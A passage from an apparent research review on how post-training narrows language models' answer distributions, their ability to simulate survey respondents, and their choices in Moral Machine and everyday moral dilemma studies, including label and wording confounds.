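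These numbers can be read as causal effects only if nothing left out of the regressions influences both the entropy of a model's answers and its score. The change of method violates this assumption, because asking for percentages affects both. The +6.46 therefore includes whatever a model gains from stating percentages instead of picking a letter. The analysis also assumes that extra entropy has the same effect on every question, although it should help where people disagree and hurt where they agree. Post-training plausibly has both a helpful and a harmful effect on these forecasts, but the sizes of the two effects are much less certain.

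### Why prediction spreads probability and reward concentrates it

Suppose that 70% of people give answer A to some question and 30% give answer B. In pretraining, a model's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual answer. In training on rewards, the score is the average reward of the model's own answers. Let raters slightly prefer A, so that A earns 1.0 and B earns 0.8. Three possible models then score as follows:

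| Model's split between A and B | Average log-probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | −0.69 | 0.900 |
| 70/30 | −0.61 | 0.940 |
| 99/1 | −1.39 | 0.998 |

Prediction training favours the 70/30 model. It penalizes the 99/1 model so heavily for underestimating the 30% who answer B that this model scores worse than a coin toss. Reward training instead favours the 99/1 model, because each percentage point moved from B to A adds 0.002 to the average reward, which keeps rising until B is gone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that simply maximizing reward always collapses the distribution in this way.

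Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the distribution that the most common version of this training would reach if it worked perfectly:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the odds of A against B start at 7 to 3, and training multiplies them by $\exp(0.2/\beta)$. The split between A and B becomes about 74/26 with $\beta=1$ and about 95/5 with $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.01$, the probability of B is almost zero. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta=0.001$, a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes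 the better answer $2.6\times10^{43}$ times as likely as the other if the two started out equally likely.

If both answers earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel and the split stays at 70/30 for any $\beta$. If raters instead score B 0.2 higher, the split at $\beta=0.1$ becomes 24/76, so the model usually gives the minority view.

Hu and colleagues explain the contrast by the direction of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Prediction training minimizes $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which weights each answer by how often people give it. Leaving out a common answer makes this sum very large, so researchers call the objective mass-covering. Reward training with a penalty minimizes $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/\sigma_i)$, where $\sigma$ is a target distribution that depends on the rewards. This weights each answer by the model's own probability, so an answer the model never gives adds nothing to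 the sum. Researchers call this objective mode-seeking because a model that can't match the whole target tends to concentrate on one of its peaks, or modes.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree with this explanation. Both sums reach their minimum of zero when the model matches its target exactly, and a flexible enough model can come close to that whichever sum it minimizes. They attribute the problem to the target, which a weak penalty and unequal rewards have already concentrated on one answer. The example supports their view, since a model that matched the target for $\beta=0.1$ exactly would still split its answers 95/5.

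However, real training falls short of the optimum, which may bring back some of the mode-seeking. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where every valid answer earns the same reward. A model can easily learn to produce one valid answer token by token, but spreading its probability over all of them in the right proportions is much harder. With a weak penalty, training therefore tends towards a single answer, even though a diverse solution would earn the same reward.

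### Post-training that keeps the spread

The theory about rewards explains only part of SimBench's results. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same kind of objective as pretraining, so it should preserve whatever spread its examples contain. Yet the largest fall came after SFT, before any training on preferences or rewards. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2's score fell from 13.83 to −20.54, then recovered to 9.42 after direct preference optimization (DPO). The 32-billion-parameter version went from 15.90 to 11.28 and then to 19.80 at the same stages. The switch from letters to percentages also happens at the SFT stage, so the 13-billion-parameter model may just have been bad at stating percentages.

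SFT data for assistants typically pairs a prompt with one good answer, so a model that fits such data well tends not to give others. Sorensen and colleagues instead used SFT data that contains disagreement. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, such as survey answers from many individuals, and trained base models to predict a series of answers from the same source. On the seven held-out datasets, the trained models were closer to the target than their base versions in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equal in 10, and worse in one. Post-training therefore doesn't have to reduce the spread of answers if the model learns to predict examples that vary as people's answers do.

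Centaur is an earlier attempt in the same direction. Its developers took the 70-billion Llama 3.1 base model and trained it further on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. Minitaur is the 8-billion version. Their SimBench scores can be set beside those of the ordinary Llama models:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.12 | 1.21 |
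| Trained on psychology experiments | 14.50 | 8.54 |
| Assistant | −0.15 | 16.56 |

Hu and colleagues class Centaur and Minitaur with the base models, so the first two rows use the same method. Training on experiments added 10 points to the smaller model's score and 7 to the larger one's. Like base models, Centaur did better the more people disagreed, while the assistant did best on questions with a consensus. Hedging can't fully explain Centaur's gain, because giving every answer equal probability would score 0 overall. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers could combine the two kinds of training, since each improves the forecasts on different questions. Oddly, though, Minitaur beat the much larger Centaur, and the 8-billion-parameter base model beat the 70-billion one, so it is hard to say how much such training would help another model.

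### Attitudes, choices and disapproved traits

The top five models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, with the best scoring about 60 on OpinionQA. They did worse at predicting people's choices between gambles and between lives in moral dilemmas. The models estimated what percentage of people would choose each option, so the result concerns how well they predict people's choices, not how they would choose themselves. Hu and colleagues nonetheless see the lower scores on choices as evidence of a "value-action gap", meaning that models' statements about values don't match their actions.

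The scoring may also account for some of the gap. In datasets where people tend to split evenly, the score divides by a smaller number, so the same error lowers the score more. Hu and colleagues' regression instead uses the raw distance and adjusts for the model and for human disagreement. In that regression, models were closer to people on the gambles (by 0.097) and the self-driving car dilemmas (by 0.044) than on the African surveys. The regression covers many more models than the top five, so it doesn't overturn the finding, but it makes it less certain that models are generally weak on choices.

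*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a separate benchmark, found a similar difference. Its simulations of computer users averaged 65.90 on attitudes and 56.14 on behaviour, with scores ranging from 0 to 100. According to the paper, attitude questions need only a rating on a scale, which a rough description of the person can often predict, while behaviour depends on details of the situation.

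The top models on SimBench did worst on three datasets, often worse than an even guess. One tests Machiavellianism by asking people whether they agree with statements such as that you should hide your real reasons unless revealing them is useful. Another asks whether conspiracy theories are true, and the third asks people to rate jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that training assistants to behave well makes it harder for them to represent people who hold such views.

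That could explain the first two, since an assistant trained to be honest and accurate may underestimate how many people endorse manipulation or believe in a conspiracy. The explanation fits the jokes less well, because developers do not generally train assistants against having a sense of humour. The people in these datasets may also be unusual. Visitors to a personality-test website chose to take the Machiavellianism test, and users of a joke recommender rated the jokes. All five of the top models are post-trained, so we can't tell from their failures alone whether post-training is responsible. Comparing them with base models on the same three datasets would be a better test.

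### Newer models

The newest models in SimBench date from spring 2025, and later tests use different questions and measures. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared more recent Claude models with people's answers to large social surveys. When the prompt asked for the whole distribution of answers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.011 and 0.023 in one set of comparisons, which is close to a perfect match. With another style of prompt, it was between 0.056 and 0.090. The same models predicted individuals' answers poorly, usually no better than a simple baseline. Newer assistants seem good at describing a population, but the wording of the request still makes a large difference.

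They do less well when they simulate members of that population one at a time. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) had several leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, simulate 4,277 participants in 15 social science studies. The error in their answer distributions was between 0.125 and 0.164, compared with 0.076 for Chiron, a model built specifically to predict human behaviour. According to the study, standard post-training makes the simulated participants too similar to each other. This can mislead researchers about an experiment's results as well as the spread of opinion, because a common measure of effect size divides the difference between two groups by the variation within them. If simulated participants vary half as much as real people, the same difference gives an effect size twice as large.

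## Why tuned models give one answer where people give many

Simulating people one at a time assumes that each call to a model works like a draw from a distribution. If 30% of people with a certain profile oppose a policy, about 30% of the model's answers should oppose it. Jang and colleagues tested whether models can do this, starting with a task that involves no opinions. When they told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability, it answered A in all 200 calls.

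### Drawing from a stated distribution

When the researchers swapped the percentages, GPT-4o answered B 200 times. So it used the instruction, but only to find the more common answer. Another instruction was to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model never answered 2, 3 or 4, but it never answered 5 either.

Changing the sampling settings can't fix this. The most relevant setting is temperature, which divides the gaps between the options' log-probabilities before the program draws an answer, so raising it makes the options' probabilities more equal. In the 70/30 test, the log-probabilities of the two letters differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, B would appear only about once in 1,600 answers. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

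Written-out reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers gave GPT-4o a standard method, which was to pick a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it fell between 0 and 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly, but it only picked numbers between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that strong models can turn a random number into a correct draw if someone else supplies the number. The failure therefore comes from how the models pick the number, because they don't spread their probability evenly over the numbers they could pick.

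GPT-4o did much better when a single reply had to cover the whole distribution. Over five targets, its average total variation distance was 0.03 when it listed 20 answers or wrote out the percentages, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. The listed answers came in almost the same order each time, so they were not 20 separate draws. For a fair coin, the model alternated heads and tails. The prompt also stated the target, so writing out the percentages shows only that the model could read them. Testing whether a model has information about people that its single answers leave out requires a prompt that doesn't contain the result.

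### Base models and their tuned versions

Jang and colleagues gave five targets to three pairs of base and tuned models: an even split over five options, a fair coin, 70/30, 40/10/0/10/40 and 50/20/10/10/10. These are the average distances from the target:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.54 |

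A model that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.54, the same as the tuned Qwen model. A model that gave every option an equal chance would score 0.18, slightly better than any of the base models.

The base models had not mastered this task before post-training. All three missed both uneven five-option targets by more than 0.20, the researchers' threshold for failure. They did show some skill on the 70/30 target, where their distances were between 0.03 and 0.15, compared with 0.20 for an even split. In one exception to the effect of tuning, the tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, closer than its base version.

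Training on rewards can't be the only cause, because Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without reinforcement learning from human feedback. OLMo 2, whose developers released a model from every stage, got worse at each one. Its distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 0.442 after reinforcement learning, so no single stage is responsible for the whole increase. However, each stage starts from the previous one's result, so the series doesn't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would do alone.

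Qwen2.5-Coder is evidence that not every long period of extra training has this effect. Its developers continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of tokens that were not instructions and answers. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

There remains a problem with the prompts. The base models saw three worked examples before each question, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models got the question in their usual chat format. The researchers therefore kept the base-style prompt fixed and changed only the parameters:

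$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

When $\alpha=0$, this is the base model, and when $\alpha=1$, it is the tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 apply part of the tuning, and $\alpha=1.25$ applies more tuning than the developers did.

| $\alpha$ | OLMo 2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
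| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The distance grows with the amount of tuning, so the parameter changes cause most of the gap. The chat format may widen it slightly for Qwen, which scored 0.540 with that format.

A larger comparison found the same direction of change. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 pairs of base and tuned models for a random whole number and calculated each number's probability directly, which avoids sampling noise. All 15 tuned models were further from an even spread than their base versions. For numbers up to 30, one small Gemma 3 model's distance from an even spread rose from 0.135 to 0.966 with tuning, and the tuned version put nearly all its probability on 17.

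### Where the variety goes

The steady decline across OLMo 2's stages does not occur in every model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from every stage of Olmo 3 and measured how much they differed in meaning, over 15 tasks from mathematics to story writing. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and almost nothing afterwards. The ordinary assistant had lost 38% by the end of SFT and lost another 23% during DPO. The SFT data for the reasoning version came from only two other models, while the assistant's data had more varied sources, which may explain why the losses fell at different stages. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety.

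These results don't contradict the OLMo 2 figures, because a model can give answers that vary in meaning without giving them in the right proportions. But they suggest that the training data matters as well as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that SFT has no built-in bias towards narrow answers, and that some models' output is more varied than the text it should match.

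The same paper mentions a way in which preference data could narrow answers even if raters had no opinion on the substance. Raters tend to prefer responses that a base model finds more likely, even among equally correct ones. Suppose this adds a reward of $\gamma\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model's distribution. The formula for reward training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ then gives

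$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\gamma/\beta}$$

If $\gamma$ is four times $\beta$, a 70/30 split between two answers becomes about 99/1 just because the majority answer was already more familiar.

### Pooled respondents and described populations

For their survey test, Jang and colleagues wrote 100 short profiles, each giving a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had GPT-4o answer all 100 questions once as each person. The distance from Pew's results was 0.46 for these pooled answers and 0.22 for GPT-4o's descriptions of the whole population. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with distances of 0.44 to 0.53 for pooled answers and 0.24 to 0.29 for descriptions.

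Here the prompt contained the question but not the poll result, so the better description must come from something the model learned in training. When the researchers drew profiles from the people who had answered each question, the distance was 0.48, no better than before, so the mix of profiles doesn't explain the gap.

The model's bad answers also don't seem to be limited to questions where it lacks information. Across the 100 questions, the error of its description was unrelated to the error of its pooled answers (a correlation of 0.008). Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the pooled answers had a larger error (0.49) than the description (0.34).

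Changing the wording, the order of the options and the position of the profile from call to call brought back some of the missing variety. The distance of GPT-4o's pooled answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. In two open models, the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution each model gave when asked to describe the population, and ended up closer to it than to an even split. This suggests that the changes drew out information the models already had and did not just add noise.

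Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, partly corrected this problem through training. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for answers that were too rare in its other attempts and penalized it for answers that were too common. The training used urn draws and opinion questions with stated percentages. On similar tests without the percentages, where the model had to work from the contents of an urn or the respondent's country, its error fell by 56% to 69%. The training took only a few hours on one graphics processor, which is unlikely to have taught the model what people in each country think.

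These results support the view that much of the loss comes from sampling rather than from a lack of knowledge about what people think. But the models' knowledge is still limited. A distance of 0.22 is large, and on unfamiliar mathematical distributions, the percentages that Arabi and colleagues' small model wrote out were as wrong as its draws.

A model can also score well at describing a country's opinions by spreading its estimates more evenly across the possible answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three tuned models to describe opinion in 66 countries and regions, and the distributions they gave were flatter than the real ones. When one model was not told the country, its description matched Mongolia second best of all, probably because Mongolian answers are nearly even.

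### Real people repeat themselves too

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o 20 of the questions 50 times each for five of the profiles. It gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of the 100 combinations of question and profile. This consistency may be realistic. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) point out in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that real people mostly give the same answer when a pollster returns ten days later. The variety in a population comes from differences between people, so a good simulation of one person should be fairly consistent.

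Many people who disagree with each other fit the same six-attribute profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, wrote profiles of 14,000 Europeans and had two models answer 15 questions as each of them. The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. Measured on the same scale, its effect on the models' answers was 2.4 to 3.2 times as large. When the models were run again with the same profile, their answers varied only 12% as much as those of people who shared a profile. The models' answers were closer to the average for each profile than most real people's were, but they gave little information about the individual.

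Pooled answers lack variety because the model hardly varies between calls and because the profiles omit most of what makes people differ. Adding randomness addresses only the first cause, and not very well. Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures and instructions to avoid stereotypes made one model's simulated people much less consistent than real ones. Recent models still lack variety. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers for members of the same US party varied less than half as much as real members' answers.

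### How far the result reaches

Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models only up to 8 billion parameters, and they ran most of their detailed tests on GPT-4o, a closed model whose base version is not public. They also tested five other tuned models, including much larger ones. Across these five models and the five targets, single answers missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. GPT-5.4 varied its answers the most. When asked for a number up to 100, it gave 59 different numbers in 200 calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the number 47 every time. Without the base versions of these models, nobody outside the companies can measure how much post-training contributed to these results.

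The targets are also artificial, since people rarely ask an assistant to imitate a weighted coin, but some practical tasks do need this ability. Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini 3 models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability. An attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a guard that chose this way. An attacker who knew which server a Gemini model inspected least often could target that server and succeed at least 96.6% of the time.

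The survey experiment is more relevant to public opinion than the coin experiment. Its main weakness is that acting as one person and describing a population are different tasks, so the 0.24 difference doesn't measure sampling failure alone.

### Reading a single answer as a value

A tuned model may recommend flipping the switch in a trolley problem 200 times out of 200 without having a firm conviction. GPT-4o chose the letter A just as consistently when told to choose it only 70% of the time, and also when the prompt gave no percentages. The share of identical answers can't show whether they come from a strong preference, a slight lean that post-training has sharpened, or an arbitrary default such as the number 47.

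An assistant asked for its own view can reasonably give the same answer every time, as a person with a settled opinion would. But this consistency doesn't measure how strong the opinion is. A better first test is to reword the question and reorder the options, because in Jang and colleagues' survey experiment these changes nearly quadrupled the average entropy of answers from the same profile. There is more reason to call a choice a stated preference if it stays the same after these changes.

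Asking a model for percentages doesn't solve the problem, because the percentages are a forecast of other people's answers. Liu and colleagues compared the answer their models described as most common in a group with the answer the models were most likely to give as a typical member of that group. The two differed on 37% of questions. To find out how strongly a model favours an outcome, researchers need to vary what the model would have to give up to get it.

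## The Moral Machine: life-and-death choices compared with people's

The Moral Machine is a set of hypothetical dilemmas that vary who dies under each choice. It began as a website for people, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. More than 2.3 million people made 39.61 million of these decisions.

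The website generated its scenarios at random, within limits, to test nine factors. Six concern the characters: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the people at risk are pedestrians or passengers, and whether sparing them requires the car to swerve. The website also randomized which of the two outcomes appeared on the left and which on the right.

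### How much each factor counts

Awad and colleagues measure each factor by its average marginal component effect. This is the change in a group's probability of being spared when one feature of the group changes, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age, it is

$$P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old})$$

Suppose people judge 100 scenarios in which a car can spare either the young or the old. In 50 of them, the car must swerve to spare the young, and people choose this 35 times. In the other 50, the car must stay on course to spare the young, and people choose this 40 times. The young are spared 75 times and the old 25 times, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

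The same answers also give the effect of staying on course. People stayed 40 times when staying spared the young and 15 times when it spared the old, so the effect is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If the car always had to swerve to spare the young, nobody could separate the two effects.

In the real data, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, compared with 0.06 for staying on course. Preferences for sparing women and pedestrians were weak. Countries also fell into three clusters with substantially different preferences, so the worldwide average may not describe any one country well.

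The human results also depend on forcing people to choose. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some Americans and Britons the usual two options and gave others a third as well, treating both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. A model that reproduces the preference for saving women found in the Moral Machine therefore matches people's forced choices, but not how most of them want a car to behave.

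### Four chat models

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put written versions of these dilemmas to four chat models. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 each got 50,000 scenarios, while GPT-4, which cost more to query, got 10,000. The prompt asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", and the model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Llama 2 made a clear choice in about 80% of scenarios and the others in at least 95%. Takemoto left out a larger Llama 2 model because it almost never chose a case.

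Most of the models, like people, preferred saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but Llama 2 was fairly neutral between humans and pets, and PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller group. GPT-4 favoured humans, larger groups and those who obey the law more strongly than people do. Every model except Llama 2 favoured women and pedestrians more strongly than people do, and slightly favoured less fit characters, whom people slightly disfavour.

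PaLM 2's preference for saving smaller groups may have been a mistake. When Takemoto asked it to explain these choices, it often said that fewer people would die, which was false. The effect measure can't distinguish a model that prefers to save fewer people from one that has miscounted.

Takemoto suggests that language models may make more uncompromising decisions than people. But the human effects are averages over millions of people who disagree with each other. One person who always saved the larger group would have an effect of 1 on that factor, as would a model that did the same.

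### More models, and a slow trend with size

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. The table compares typical effects for two OpenAI families with the human values, some of which vary slightly within the paper:

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
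| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Not every preference was exaggerated. GPT-4o's effect for the young over the old was only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people.

The researchers compare all nine effects at once by treating them as the coordinates of a point and measuring the straight-line distance between each model's point and people's. GPT-4 was closest, at 0.6 to 0.8. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, although open models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9.

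Choosing by coin toss would give an effect of zero on every factor. Based on the human values in the paper, its distance from people would be about 1.1 to 1.2. The median open model was no closer to people than that, and the median proprietary model was only somewhat closer.

Newer versions were not reliably closer either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

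*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, January 2026) estimated the effect of size more precisely by testing 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The distance between the models' choices and people's fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size, so halving it would take roughly a thousand times as many parameters. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer to people, especially the smaller models. A later release date made no difference after accounting for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear.

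Accounts of this work still usually mention the exaggeration. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, says that larger models come close to people's average preferences but answer almost deterministically where people's answers are more graded. It adds that the match is good in some languages and poor in others.

### Changing the labels changes the answers

These comparisons assume that models respond to what happens in each dilemma. Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this assumption in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They first repeated Takemoto's experiment on Llama 2 and got nearly identical results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios, Llama 2 nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

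A model that always chooses "(B)" should show no moral preferences if each trait appears equally often under both labels. Oh and Demberg therefore checked Takemoto's scenarios and found that the traits were unbalanced. In scenarios about group size, for example, they counted the larger group under "Case 1" 6,256 times and under "Case 2" 2,086 times. Species, age, status, fitness and gender were similarly unbalanced. By these counts, a model that answered "Case 1" every time would show effects with a magnitude of about 0.5 on all six factors.

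Two other factors were completely tied to the labels. In scenarios that set pedestrians against passengers, the pedestrians always had the same label. Swerving and staying on course also had fixed labels. A preference for the pedestrians' label would look exactly like a preference for pedestrians.

Choosing by label alone could produce an effect of at most about 0.5 for species or group size, so it can't account for GPT-4's earlier effects of over 0.9. The strong preferences for pedestrians are much less secure. Ahmad and Takemoto, who followed the earlier method for generating scenarios, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash's effect for this factor changed from −0.7 to +0.7 between versions. A switch from favouring one label to favouring the other could have caused that.

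The trend with size may have a similar problem. If larger models rely less on labels, their choices will move closer to people's on unbalanced scenarios even if their moral preferences stay the same. The 2026 study also follows the 2024 method, and Takemoto cites Oh and Demberg only to say that different prompts might change the numbers.

### Which preferences survive rewording

Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios with balanced traits and tested eight post-trained models. Two were versions of OLMo, which still answered mostly by label, choosing "Case 2" 99% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 96% after direct preference optimization (DPO). Larger models had clearer preferences, but these differed from those Takemoto had reported on many factors.

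The researchers then gave four open models 16 versions of the prompt. Some reversed the order of the options, and others changed only the punctuation or asked which case was better "for you". As a control, they also wrote scenarios with an obvious answer, in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody:

| Model | Answers changed by using (A)/(B) | Same answer to all 16 prompts | Correct when one option killed nobody (Case labels) |
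|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 38% | 0.01% | 88% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36% | 1.3% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 20% | 12.6% | 99% |

Giving the same answer to all 16 prompts is a demanding test. A model with an independent 13% chance of changing its answer each time would pass in only about 12% of scenarios.

Another test used scenarios that differed in a single trait and compared each model's answers to three versions of the prompt at a time. If the model chose at random, the three answers would not all match 75% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they failed to match 16% of the time on humans against pets and 22% on larger against smaller groups. Much of this disagreement came from one unusual format that listed "Case 2" before "Case 1". The rates were 45% for status, 59% for both age and fitness, and 70% for gender,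 which is close to the rate for random choices.

Oh and Demberg reject the earlier conclusions that models' moral preferences align with people's and that models have human-level moral reasoning. They are right about the smaller models and about most of the weaker preferences. But they go too far in rejecting all the earlier findings, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama's preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer mostly remained after the rewording.

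They also point out that the large models almost always choose correctly when one option kills nobody, and argue that these models therefore understand the task but can't reason reliably about conflicting moral values. Another possible explanation is that a model with no preference between men and women still has to pick a case, so any small change in the prompt can change its answer. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted this indifference to gender.

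Oh and Demberg recommend that researchers balance the traits across labels and positions, as they would in an experiment with people. They also recommend repeating each dilemma with several labels and wordings and reporting how often the answer changes.

### ChatGPT and Claude on sacrificial dilemmas

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, January 2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 moral dilemmas of older kinds, many of which involve harming one person to save several. It compared their answers with those that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had given in earlier studies.

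In one trolley problem, 26.9% of people chose to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, 34% to divert it towards one worker, and 39.2% to do nothing. Both assistants diverted the trolley. When the only choice was whether to push the man, both refused, as did 63% of people who read the question in Persian and 50% of those who read it in Arabic.

The assistants sometimes accepted sacrificing one person. In the role of a hospital director, both would take their son off a ventilator to save five patients, which 55.5% of people found acceptable. In another version, moving the son to a better hospital would save him but infect and kill nurses. Both assistants opposed the move, while 47% of people supported it.

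The models' answers also differed from each other. In one dilemma, a driver could save a mother and her children by swerving into an elderly woman. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT gave swerving a 3 and Claude gave it a 6.

Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the assistants' judgments depend on the situation and don't simply favour the best overall outcome. The answers fit that conclusion, but the study has only one answer per dilemma from each assistant, obtained through its public website. One answer can't show whether an assistant would repeat it, or how the distribution of its answers compares with people's.

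Newer versions often answered differently from older ones. ChatGPT 4 and 5 agreed on 82.4% of the choices, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 on 70.6%. The researchers also reordered the options, but their summary gives only the agreement between versions, so the effect of order is unclear.

### The missing base models

None of these studies compares a base model with its post-trained version. The four models in Takemoto's original study were chat models, and Barabadi and colleagues used commercial assistants. Oh and Demberg tested OLMo after SFT and after DPO, but not the base model. Ahmad and Takemoto write that their 52 models include base models, but they don't say which ones or report those results separately. For the 2026 study, Takemoto prioritized tuned versions because base models often answer conversational prompts unreliably.

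We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4's nearly absolute preference for humans over pets was already present after pretraining, or whether post-training strengthened a milder one. In 2024, Takemoto suggested that Western training text might explain why some models put so much weight on saving more lives and on saving women. This is plausible, but testing it would require base models, ideally trained on different collections of text. The trend with size doesn't show whether the preferences come from pretraining either, because larger models may also respond differently to post-training.

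OLMo's developers have released its base version, so researchers could run the missing comparison. They would need to use balanced scenarios and average over both labels and both orders.

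## Everyday moral dilemmas: the lean towards inaction and towards "no"

Unlike the Moral Machine studies, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared a base model with its chat version. It used more realistic dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices or allow medically assisted suicide, and found two biases in assistants. They showed omission bias, which means favouring inaction over action when the consequences don't justify it, and they leaned towards answering "no" regardless of what "no" meant in the question.

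Some prompts in these studies asked the model to answer as a person would, so a biased answer is a bad prediction of people. Others asked the model for advice, and a biased answer to those is an unreliable stated preference. The answers had no consequences, so the studies don't test what the models would do if their choices did.

### Twenty-two dilemmas

The first study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. In 13 of them, weighing costs and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the greater good.

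In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that this was true whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. If the models had favored inaction only when acting broke a rule, the rule alone might have explained their answers.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. On these figures, all of the models' extra altruism came from cases that required no action, so they may not be more generous in general. Unless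 the same problems appeared in both forms, differences in their content could explain part of the gap between the models' two rates.

### Separating the two biases

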